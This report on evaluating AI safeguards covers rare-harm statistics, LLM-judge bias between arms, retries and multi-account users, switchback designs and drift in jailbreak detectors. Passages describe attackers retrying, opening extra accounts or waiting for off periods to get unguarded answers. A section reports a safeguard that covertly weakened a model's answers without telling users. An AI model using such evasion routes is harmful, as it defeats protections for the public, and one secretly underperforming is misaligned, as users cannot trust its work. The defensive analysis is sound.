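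If each arm has 1,000 requests and neither shows any harm, the safeguard might still prevent harm on up to about 0.3% of requests, or cause it on as many. With harm weighted 40 times as heavily as help, a difference of 0.3 percentage points in the harm rate is worth 0.12 per request, three times policy f's gain in the invented population.

When a sample contains no harmful outcomes, the usual 95% interval for the harm rate runs from zero to zero, as if the provider had proved that harm never happens. This is because the standard error of an estimated rate p̂ is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is zero when p̂ is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this failure and a related one, in which the interval extends below 0 or above 1.

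When harm is rare, a confidence interval can be unreliable even if the estimator is unbiased. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the estimates from experiments with 10,000 requests average exactly one in 10,000. But 37% of those experiments contain no harmful outcomes and produce an interval of zero width, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The interval relies on a normal approximation whose accuracy depends on the number of harmful outcomes, and only one is expected here.

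Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for a single rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is another option, which is exact but usually wider than necessary. To compare two arms of equal size, a provider can count the harmful outcomes in each. If the safeguard changes nothing, each outcome is equally likely to fall in either arm, so five would all land in the same arm 1 time in 16, and six would 1 time in 32. A two-sided test of this kind at the 5% level therefore can't detect any effect with fewer than six harmful outcomes, however many requests the experiment covers.

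A provider can do some of the work offline by sampling many answers to the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of a harmful answer with 5% of the samples that plain sampling needs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most dangerous queries in a small test to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. Both methods measure harmful answers rather than the harm that results from them.

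### Substitutes for real harm

Providers rarely learn what users do with an answer, so experiments record a substitute, which statisticians call a surrogate outcome. For AI systems, this is usually a rating of the answer by a judge model, a language model instructed to score other models' output.

Waiting longer for the real outcome helps only partly. An experiment that ends after a month misses any later harm. If the fallback model's weaker answer delays an attack from two weeks to two months, the safeguard will appear to have prevented it.

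The best-known condition for a good substitute, proposed by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989, is that the real outcome should be independent of the treatment once the substitute is known. For a safeguard, this means that two answers with the same rating must be equally likely to lead to harm, whichever model wrote them. This could fail if a judge rates two exploits as equally harmful because both look like working code, when only the stronger model's exploit runs.

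A rating can correlate strongly with the real outcome and still lead to the wrong policy. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a treatment raises the substitute outcome by 1 for everyone and lowers the real outcome by 1 for everyone. A background characteristic, present in half of the units, raises both outcomes by α. The correlation between them is then (α² − 1)/(α² + 5), which is 0.94 when α is 10. Choosing the best rule for the substitute would mean treating everyone, even though treating no one is best for the real outcome. Similarly, a judge could easily tell dangerous topics from harmless ones and still misjudge the safeguard's effect.

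Without a cap on the share treated, Xu and colleagues show that the best rule for the substitute is also best for the real outcome if the two treatment effects have the same sign for every kind of unit. With a cap, the order matters too. Their third example has two equally common kinds of unit. With numbers chosen to fit their formulas, and with safeguards in place of a general treatment, it looks like this:

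| Kind of request | Safeguard's effect on the rating | Effect on the real outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bluntly worded | +5 | +1 |
| Subtly worded | +3 | +3 |

The safeguard helps with both blunt and subtle requests on both measures. But if the provider can guard only half of all requests, a rule based on the rating selects the blunt ones and gains an average of 0.5 per request. Selecting at random gains 1.0, and the best rule, which selects the subtle ones, gains 1.5.

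Xu and colleagues propose three measures of this problem. Surrogate regret is the loss compared with the best rule (1.0 here), surrogate gain is the improvement over treating no one (0.5), and surrogate efficiency is the improvement over a lottery (−0.5). Surrogate efficiency is the PAPE of the rule learned from the substitute, measured on the real outcome. Their estimators work when the substitute and the real outcome come from different samples, so a provider could rate every answer and follow up on only some users. The provider would still need data on the real outcome, but a shortage of such data is the reason for using a substitute when harm is rare.

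Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proposes another check, which is whether past product changes that improved an offline score also improved the online outcome. A score can fail this check even when Prentice's condition holds within every experiment. In 183 tests of headlines from the website Upworthy, a judge model rated how informative the headlines were, and its ratings explained about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks. Informative headlines needn't attract clicks, so the result mainly shows that a precise score can measure the wrong thing. Applying the check to safeguards would require a long record of randomized changes with known effects on harm, which probably no provider has.

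### Judge errors that differ between arms

Even when the harmfulness of the answer is an acceptable substitute, the judge can misjudge it. Suppose 2% of unguarded answers and 1% of guarded ones are truly harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in both arms. It also calls some harmless answers harmful.

| False-alarm rate | Judged harmful, unguarded | Judged harmful, guarded | Apparent reduction |
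| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No judge errors at all | 2.00% | 1.00% | 1.00 points |
| 1% in both arms | 2.78% | 1.89% | 0.89 points |
| 1% unguarded, 2% guarded | 2.78% | 2.88% | −0.10 points |

In the second row, the measured harm rate without the safeguard is 0.90 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.78%. If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the safeguard, misjudgment multiplies the difference in harm by 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89, and it can't reverse the difference as long as the judge is better than chance. In the last row, the judge raises one extra false alarm per hundred harmless answers when the safeguard is on, which makes a safeguard that halves harm look slightly harmful.

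Randomization doesn't correct this. It makes the requests in the two arms alike on average, but the judge reads the answers, which the safeguard changes. The difference in means is still unbiased for the safeguard's effect on the judge's labels, but that isn't the same as its effect on harm. More data make the estimate more precise without removing this error. With a million requests per arm, the 95% interval in the last row would run from a 0.05-point to a 0.15-point increase in harm.

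Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for the distortion. In each arm, let

b = (false-alarm rate × share of harmless answers) − (miss rate × share of harmful answers)

The error in the measured difference equals b in the guarded arm minus b in the unguarded arm. In the last row, b is 1.88 points in the guarded arm and 0.78 in the unguarded arm, so the judge's errors add 1.10 points to a true change of −1.00.

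Unequal miss rates can similarly distort the measured effect when what the judge looks for is common. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the share of good answers by 2.0 percentage points, but the judge is three points less likely to recognize a good answer from the new version, so the measured effect is −0.25 points.

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If the harm rates in the two arms are one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, as before, and the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate in both, more than 99% of the answers it flags are false alarms. The noise they add raises the required sample from 470,000 to nearly 80 million requests per arm. A gap of 0.005 percentage points between the two false-alarm rates would be enough to reverse the result.

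### How reliable safety judges are

With a fallback, the answers in the two arms come from different models, so a judge could plausibly make more errors in one arm than in the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers do worse on other models' answers because the language differs. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style by rewriting the same answers as bullet points, news or stories. People gave the rewritten answers almost the same labels as the originals. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% and another's from 50% to 70%. A third judge did not miss more harm but raised more false alarms.

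In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 LLM judges and found that apologetic phrases alone could shift their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, may offer the most relevant evidence for safeguards. People and a judge labeled the same 500 answers. The judge missed 3 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as prevention advice. A cautious fallback model is likely to write many answers like that, so the judge would raise more false alarms in the guarded arm.

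A judge can also err by calling harmful answers safe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers, and 13 of its 14 errors were of this kind. The judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) was 98.6% accurate on 624 answers, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 0.8%. But more than half of those answers were harmful. If only 1% of live answers were harmful, the same error rates would make about 70% of its flags false alarms.

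Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found six judges fairly dependable on overt harm such as violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their priors. A provider therefore can't assume that a judge will apply the provider's definition of harm just because the instructions contain it. Many of the judges in these studies are small or old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

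A scorer can be accurate overall and still make more errors in one arm than another. Crayton compared how often models made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. Those rates came from small samples, so some of the spread may be chance. On 300 matched cases, though, the scorer found a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, compared with 2.3 points using the reference labels, which also came from a language model.

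### Correcting the judge with human labels

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of answers in each arm, without telling them which arm an answer came from. Prediction-powered inference then uses these labels to remove the judge's average error. Let J be 1 if the judge calls an answer harmful and H be 1 if a person does. The estimated harm rate in one arm is

ĥ = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ + (1/m) Σ (Hⱼ − Jⱼ)

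The first sum covers n answers that only the judge rated, and the second covers m answers with both labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimator is unbiased at any sample size. The two averages of J have the same expected value, so they cancel in expectation and leave the average of H. The estimator has the same structure as a doubly robust estimator, with the judge as the model of outcomes.

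The variance is Var(J)/n + Var(H − J)/m, so a judge with many false alarms can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ:

ĥ = (1/m) Σ Hⱼ + λ [(1/n) Σ Jᵢ − (1/m) Σ Jⱼ]

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge's labels. The next table returns to the example in which the safeguard appears to do harm. Each arm has 100,000 judged answers and another 5,000 with both labels.

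| Method | Average estimated reduction | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | −0.10 points | 0.07 |
| Human labels alone | 1.00 points | 0.24 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.00 points | 0.26 |
| PPI++ with the best λ in each arm | 1.00 points | 0.18 |

Here the original method does slightly worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ weights the judge's ratings by a λ of about 0.61 in the unguarded arm and 0.30 in the guarded arm, where the judge is less accurate. Matching its precision with human labels alone would take 80% more of them.

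The standard error falls further, to about 0.13, if people label every answer the judge flags, use the rest of the 5,000 labels on a random sample of unflagged answers, and weight the results suitably. Checking only the flagged answers can't reveal what the judge missed. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows this problem in a study where a language model identified remote jobs in LinkedIn postings. The jobs it labeled remote passed a precision check, but it had missed better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small. A blind audit of both the jobs labeled remote and those labeled not remote corrected the estimate.

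The labels must also come from both arms. Another standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate to estimate the true rate. If a provider pools those error rates across arms, the correction divides the measured difference by a single positive number, so it cannot correct a wrong sign. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem when comparing two models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but with shared error rates and one of the judges, the estimated difference was −33 points, with an interval from −49 to −19. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the sign right but overestimated the difference at +14.9 points.

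*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests corrected with prediction-powered inference kept their false-positive rates close to the intended level on real data from LLM judges.

These methods replace the judge's opinion of an answer with a person's, so they don't show whether the answer led to harm. They are also imprecise when harmful answers are very rare. If people read 5,000 random answers that the judge called harmless and find no harm, up to 0.06% of such answers could still be harmful, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. That is six times the unguarded harm rate of one in 10,000.

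## Retries, conversations and users who appear many times

Neyman's framework assumes that applying the safeguard to one request doesn't change the outcome of another. This is doubtful on live traffic, because people who get a weaker answer may try again. The same person may also send dozens of requests during one experiment, in which case the requests are not independent draws from a population.

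### How one fallback affects later requests

The table lists facts from Anthropic's description of what happens after a fallback in the Claude apps, along with the quantity each fact makes ambiguous.

| In the Claude apps | What becomes ambiguous |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation stays on Opus after a switch | Y(0) for later requests, because Opus answers them even if no classifier flags them |
| The user can switch back to Fable | T, because the system applied the safeguard and the user then undid it |
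| The user can edit the message and retry | n and X, because the edited request exists only as a result of the first decision |
| The user can turn off automatic switching | Y(1), which may mean an answer from Opus or a paused conversation |
| The user sees a notice of the switch | Y(1), which combines the effect of a weaker answer with the effect of knowing about it |
| The classifiers read the whole conversation | f(X), because an earlier answer can change whether a later request gets flagged |

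For example, a coin flip might assign the fallback only to the second of five requests in a conversation. Unless the experiment overrides the switch, Opus also answers the last three, which are labeled unguarded in the data. This makes the two arms look more alike than they should.

Developers who set up fallbacks in Anthropic's API face a similar problem. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing", which sends later requests in a conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. No model declines these requests, so the responses carry no record of a refusal, and an analyst who counts refusals would classify them as unguarded.

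OpenAI says that a high volume of recent requests that look risky can trigger additional checks on every request from the account. For an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases, but GPT-5.6 still has both.

Requests can also affect each other through the user's patience. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 answers from a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. The effect of one refusal therefore depended on how many others the person had seen. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information rather than safety, so the evidence for safeguards is indirect.

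### Three tries and a fair coin

Suppose a fair coin decides whether each flagged request gets the safeguard. An attacker sends the same request until an unguarded answer arrives, and gives up after three tries. The chance that the system guards all three is ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%, so 87.5% of such attackers get an unguarded answer, compared with none if the provider guarded every flagged request.

The experiment also underestimates how much the safeguard helps. The next table shows how many attackers eventually get an unguarded answer, depending on what the system does at each attempt.

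| Attempt | Attackers who make it | Succeed if the system guards it | Succeed if it doesn't | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 100% | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Third | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

Guarding a single attempt lowers the success rate by an average of 43 points across all attempts, while guarding every attempt would lower it by 100 points. More data would not close this gap.

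Withholding the safeguard less often helps. If only 3% of flagged requests go unguarded, 8.7% of attackers succeed within three tries and the measured difference rises to 97 points, because the experiment is much closer to full deployment.

Retries can also hide lost help. A benign user whose question falls back may retry and get Fable by luck, whereas under full deployment the classifier would probably flag the question again. An experiment with a fair coin can therefore understate both the harm prevented and the help lost, so a combined score could be too high or too low.

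### The effect on a request and the effect on a user

A safeguard's effect on a request is the difference it makes to that one answer, while its effect on a user is the difference it makes to what the person ends up with after every retry, edit and change of model. For example, a programmer might succeed on the first try without the safeguard but need three tries with it. The success rate per request then falls from 100% to 33%, although the programmer finishes the task either way and loses only some time.

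A provider deciding whether to launch a policy mostly needs to know its effect on users, which is also harder to observe. One person interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbots in mental health support, switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's logs would show that this person stopped asking, but not that they had switched.

Randomization also doesn't justify every comparison between users. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) point out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned, but not the effect of the conversation that follows, because the user helps write it. In their example, a therapist calms a chatbot instructed to be uncivil, while an internet troll provokes it further. Similarly, a provider can't learn the effect of staying on Opus by comparing users who stayed with users who switched back,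 because the users chose whether to stay.

### Assigning whole conversations or accounts

A provider can prevent some of these problems by tossing a fair coin once per conversation and keeping the result. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports tests of a coding agent in which users kept the same version when they returned to an old conversation but could get another version in a new one. For a safeguard, this method stops users from changing their assignment by editing a message. But an attacker who opens three conversations still has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one unguarded answer.

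Randomizing by account lowers that chance to 50% for someone with one account. With three accounts it is 87.5% again, and some groups have far more than three. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Conversely, one company account may serve thousands of people.

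Users with multiple accounts also distort the estimate. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (2020) analyzes the same problem in online advertising, where one shopper appears under several browser cookies. If every record has the same probability of treatment, the raw estimate shrinks by a factor equal to the number of records per user. For example, if each user had three accounts, the measured effect would be a third of the true effect. Without further assumptions, the bias can go in either direction.

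Interference within accounts also removes much of the advantage of ex-post evaluation, which randomizes the safeguard itself. If a user's requests affect each other, the provider needs users whose coin flips all matched the policy. With a fair coin, that is one in 32 users with five requests, and about one in a million users with 20. *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference* (Zhang and Imai, 2023) shows that the usual weighted estimator becomes very imprecise for this reason.

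One proposed estimator assumes that the effects of treating different members of a cluster add up, so a cluster is informative even when only some of its randomized decisions match the policy's. If a fair coin sets each decision, the cluster's weight is one plus the number of matches minus the number of mismatches. For a cluster of five requests, this weight ranges from −4 to 6, whereas the usual weight is either 0 or 32.

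The effects of guarding each retry don't add up in this way. If every attacker makes three attempts and does harm unless the system guards all three, then on average the additive estimator gives harm rates of 50% with the safeguard always on and 125% with it always off, while the true rates are 0% and 100%. Zhang and Imai also offer a version that allows interactions, but if it includes all possible interactions, it is the same as the usual estimator.

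An ex-ante design is simpler here. The provider assigns each account to either policy f or the comparison rule, and f then decides request by request within the accounts assigned to it. Accounts replace requests as the units in Li and Imai's assumptions, and the difference in means works as before. The provider should calculate one outcome per account, because retries change how many requests each account sends.

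### What repeated users do to the variance

Assigning accounts makes the experiment less precise. Take m requests from one user, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. The variance of their average is

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With m requests per user and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent requests. For 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 2,000 requests from 100 users give only as much precision as about 417 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of requests from the same 100 users would be equivalent to only 500, so the provider needs more users to get more precision than that.

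The standard error grows by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of 4.8. Policy f's gain of 0.040, which was about five standard errors above zero with 2,000 independent requests, would be only 2.3 standard errors above zero.

Heavy users make this worse. If half of the users send 2 requests and the other half send 38, the average is still 20, but the factor is about 8. Serious harm may be especially concentrated. If 47 harmful outcomes all come from five accounts, they provide little evidence about how the safeguard affects other attackers.

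Accounting for clustering can change a study's conclusion. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) compares refusals in 450 logged conversations. GPT-3.5 refused at least once in 36.0% of its conversations and GPT-4 in 27.2% (p = 0.049). The p-value rose to 0.079 when the researchers accounted for conversations from the same IP address, and they did not interpret the difference further.

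If the provider randomizes each request instead, every user appears in both arms, and stable differences between users mostly cancel out of the estimated effect. The provider therefore has to choose between precision and protection from interference. The cancellation doesn't help estimate a policy's value, because the value is an average level and its estimate depends on which users are in the sample.

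### Alternating the policy over time

A switchback experiment turns the safeguard on for everyone in some periods and off in others, in random order. A user who retries from another account within the same period can't get a different assignment, because every account has the same one.

The main difficulty is carryover, when the treatment in one period affects outcomes in the next. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls this interference across time and gives it as a reason not to switch too often. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the number of periods, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods. Discarding the data just after each switch reduces this to little more than four times as many. A provider could discard the first hour or so after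 each switch to let sticky routing expire, but some conversations in the Claude apps would stay on Opus for much longer.

Switchbacks are also imprecise, because precision depends on the number of assignments, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains. Suppose a provider switches daily for four weeks, with 14 days on and 14 off, and the daily average outcome has a standard deviation of 0.02. Even with millions of requests a day, the standard error is at least 0.02 × √(1/14 + 1/14) = 0.0076, about the same as with the 2,000 independent requests above. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) gets more assignments by running switchbacks on many units at once. If those units are accounts, people with several accounts become a problem again.

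The larger objection to using a switchback for safeguards is that nobody has the protection during an "off" period. An attacker with a single account can wait for such a period. A switchback is therefore suitable only where the provider would seriously consider removing the safeguard for everyone.

### Micro-randomized trials

Researchers use micro-randomized trials to study repeated decisions for the same person directly, allowing for the decisions to affect each other. They developed the design for health apps that repeatedly decide whether to send a message. *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) mentions hundreds or thousands of randomizations per participant. The *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) is a recent example with AI and measures an outcome soon after each randomized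 decision.

The trial estimates a causal excursion effect, which *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) defines as the difference between treating and not treating at one moment, for people who have been treated on the trial's usual schedule until then. Earlier decisions may affect later outcomes, but one person's treatment must not affect another person.

The result depends on the trial's assignment schedule. Suppose a fallback lowers a user's outcome by 0.05 if the previous request didn't fall back and by 0.20 if it did. The average effect is then −0.125 in a trial that guards half of all requests and −0.065 in one that guards 10%. If the provider guarded everything, the effect of each fallback after the first would be −0.20.

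The 43-point difference in the retry example is also an average excursion effect. It correctly measures the effect of guarding one more attempt while the coin still decides the others. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) presents this dependence on the trial's randomization as useful, because the effect shows whether to treat more or less often than the trial did. That would help a provider adjust a safeguard in small steps, but it doesn't show what full deployment would do.

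### Keeping each user in one fold

Cross-fitting must put all of a user's requests in the same fold. Otherwise the router is trained on some of that user's requests and tested on others.

Suppose a safeguard has no effect and 100 users send 20 requests each. The provider assigns half of the accounts to the safeguard. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a within-user correlation of 0.2. Random five-fold splitting puts about 16 of each user's requests in the training data and 4 in the test data.

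A router may identify users from their files, projects or writing style. It would then learn to repeat the experiment's decision for users who did well and reverse it for users who did badly. On the held-out requests, the users who did well tend to do well again, and the router's decision matches the experiment's only on their requests. The router therefore appears to gain 0.096 per request when its true gain is zero. If each user is in only one fold, the router is tested only on users who were not in its training data, and the estimated gain averages zero.

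Randomizing individual requests would remove most of this error. But if the safeguard's effect really differs between users, a router that has learned how each user responds would still score better on users it was trained on than on new ones.

Statisticians disagree about whether double machine learning, which uses cross-fitting for auxiliary models, needs the same precaution. Users of the software package *ddml* (2023) are advised to assign folds by cluster, and *xtdml* (2025) keeps each unit's whole history in one fold. *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (Balkus, Laith and Hejazi, 2026) proves that the precaution is usually unnecessary in large samples. In the paper's simulations, a scheme designed to separate correlated units had more bias and variance in small samples than ordinary random splitting.

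However, they accept that keeping test data separate from correlated training data is justified when the goal is to estimate a model's performance on new data. This is the goal when evaluating a router, so their result is not a reason to split a user's requests between folds.

### Hidden safeguards and blinding

In medical trials, researchers often conceal which treatment a patient received, so that the patient's beliefs don't affect the outcome. Blinding users to a safeguard would mean hiding it from them. Anthropic briefly hid a safeguard from users in June 2026, though not as an experiment.

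At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the disclosure from the model's 319-page system card. The safeguard made Fable's own answers less effective without notifying users, for example by modifying the prompt, instead of switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

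Researchers objected strongly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics thought a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

Anthropic also described the drawbacks of visible safeguards in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to develop. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could launch it quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic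 gave no false-positive rates for either version, so the size of any increase is unknown.

Hiding a safeguard in an experiment may change the routing policy as well as what users know. If the visible version flags more requests, comparing outcomes before and after the change would mix the effect of notifying users with the effect of flagging more requests.

A hidden safeguard would reduce interference, because users who don't know they got a weaker answer have less reason to retry or switch models. But a hidden false positive may harm a user more, since the user might rely on the weaker answer instead of looking for a better one. After the reaction in June, a provider would also lose a great deal of trust if it secretly weakened answers for an experiment.

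A provider could partly blind users without deceiving them by showing everyone in the disputed band the same notice, that either of two models may have written the answer, and leaving out the model's name. This would separate the effect of the weaker answer from the effect of the notice. But Anthropic labels each fallback response with the model that wrote it, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that all fallbacks are transparent. Anthropic would have to suspend that practice during the experiment.

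An experiment for a launch decision doesn't need to blind users. If the deployed safeguard will come with a notice, the retries, complaints and departures that follow are part of the safeguard's effect, so the experiment should include them.

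## Attackers and changing traffic

A randomized experiment measures how well a policy does on the requests in the experiment. To apply the result to next month's traffic, a provider has to assume that both sets of requests come from the same population, which is the random-sampling assumption in Neyman's framework. This assumption fails on live systems for at least three reasons: traffic drifts, engineers update the models and classifiers, and people react to the policy.

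### Drift, updates and reactions

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured drift with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. For a detector trained on the first month and not updated, the share of jailbreaks missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels helped a lot, because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. The study assumed that attackers were not trying to evade this particular detector.

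A model update can suddenly change how a routing policy behaves. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze it, and then updated the underlying model. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. But the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, changed by at most 0.0058, so a provider that checked only this measure would have missed the problem.

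A classifier that reads only text would flag the same requests after such an update, but the model would answer them differently. Either way, an experiment on the old version evaluates a combination of classifier and model that no longer exists.

People also change their behavior in response to a rule. *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020) gives the example of a shop that uses online behavior to offer discounts to thrifty customers, which gives other customers a reason to imitate them. Similarly, users who learn what triggers a safeguard can word their requests differently.

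### Changes in the mix and changes in outcomes

A change in traffic can affect the mix of requests, the outcomes of the same requests, or both. In the invented population, policy f's gain over never guarding is 0.10 × 0.50 from the risky requests minus 0.05 × 0.20 from the benign ones it flags, or 0.040. If risky requests fall from 10% of traffic to 1% and ordinary ones replace them, the gain becomes 0.01 × 0.50 − 0.05 × 0.20 = −0.005. The gain also falls to −0.005 if the mix stays the same but attackers learn to get nearly everything they want from the weaker model, reducing the safeguard's effect on risky requests from 0.50 to 0.05.

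If only the mix has changed, the provider can correct the old experiment's estimate by reweighting its requests. Each request's weight is its kind's expected share of future traffic divided by that kind's share of the experiment. Here the weights are 0.1 for risky requests, 1 for risky-looking ones and about 1.13 for ordinary ones, and the weighted estimate averages −0.005, which is the correct value. If the outcomes have changed instead, every weight is 1, so the estimate stays at 0.040.

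*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in classifiers that act only when they are confident enough. When requests outside the classifier's scope rose to 30% of traffic, its precision (the share of its decisions that were right) fell to 75%. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 93.5%, but the classifier then handled only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed but the requests did not, reweighting had no shift in requests to correct, and only fresh labels helped. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

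Outcomes can change even if neither the users nor the provider does anything differently. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a hypothetical example in which someone tricks a model into finding Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behavior gets the lowest rating. As other tools catch up, a safeguard's benefit can shrink in the same way.

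Reweighting has practical limits too. The provider has to predict the future mix of requests, and no weight can make up for a kind of request absent from the experiment. Large weights also reduce precision. If the provider expected 30% risky requests and 50% ordinary ones, its 2,000 requests would give only about as much precision as 1,370 unweighted requests. When requests are free text rather than three categories, software has to estimate the weights from numerical representations of the requests. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this step failed silently for three of four safety classifiers. Leong tested compressing the representations to 32 dimensions on only one kind of shift, where it improved the results.

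### Routers on unfamiliar categories

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how safety routers handle unfamiliar requests. Its routers choose which of several models should answer a request. The paper uses published results from HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks, in which 44 models all answered the same 393 harmful prompts. An answer counted as harmful if either of two automated judges flagged it.

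Evaluators usually compare a router with the best single model. At least one major benchmark picks that model using the test results, whereas a provider would have to pick it from earlier data. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the advantage of this hindsight both with prompts split at random between training and testing and with whole categories of prompts held out for testing. The table gives differences in the share of harmful answers, with the figures for two models averaged over many pairs.

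| | 2 models | 44 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage of hindsight, random split | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Advantage of hindsight, categories held out | 0.045 | 0.113 |
| Router's advantage over a fairly chosen model, categories held out | 0.007 | 0.031 |

Choosing a model in hindsight helps more on unfamiliar categories because the safest model on the training prompts is more often the wrong choice there. With two models and a random split, that choice was wrong about 6% of the time and added 4 percentage points of harm when it was wrong. With categories held out, it was wrong 21% of the time and added 20 points.

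The router's own advantage on unfamiliar categories was small, with a median of zero. In 82% to 91% of cases, it sent every test request to the same model that a fair comparison would have picked. Nearly all of its average advantage came from sometimes choosing a better single model for all requests, rather than from sending different requests to different models. When the data were split randomly, the router beat even the model chosen with hindsight. It could recognize the categories it had trained on, and its AUROC for predicting harmful answers was 0.86, compared with 0.65 on new categories.

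These numbers depend heavily on the data. Bhatti and Vaddina examined seven sets of safety tests and found a large effect only on this one. Much of that effect came from copyright prompts. Removing them reduced the difference between the two kinds of split from 0.041 to 0.011 for pairs of models. The advantage of hindsight with 44 models was 0.113 under the combined label but only 0.012 under one judge's label alone.

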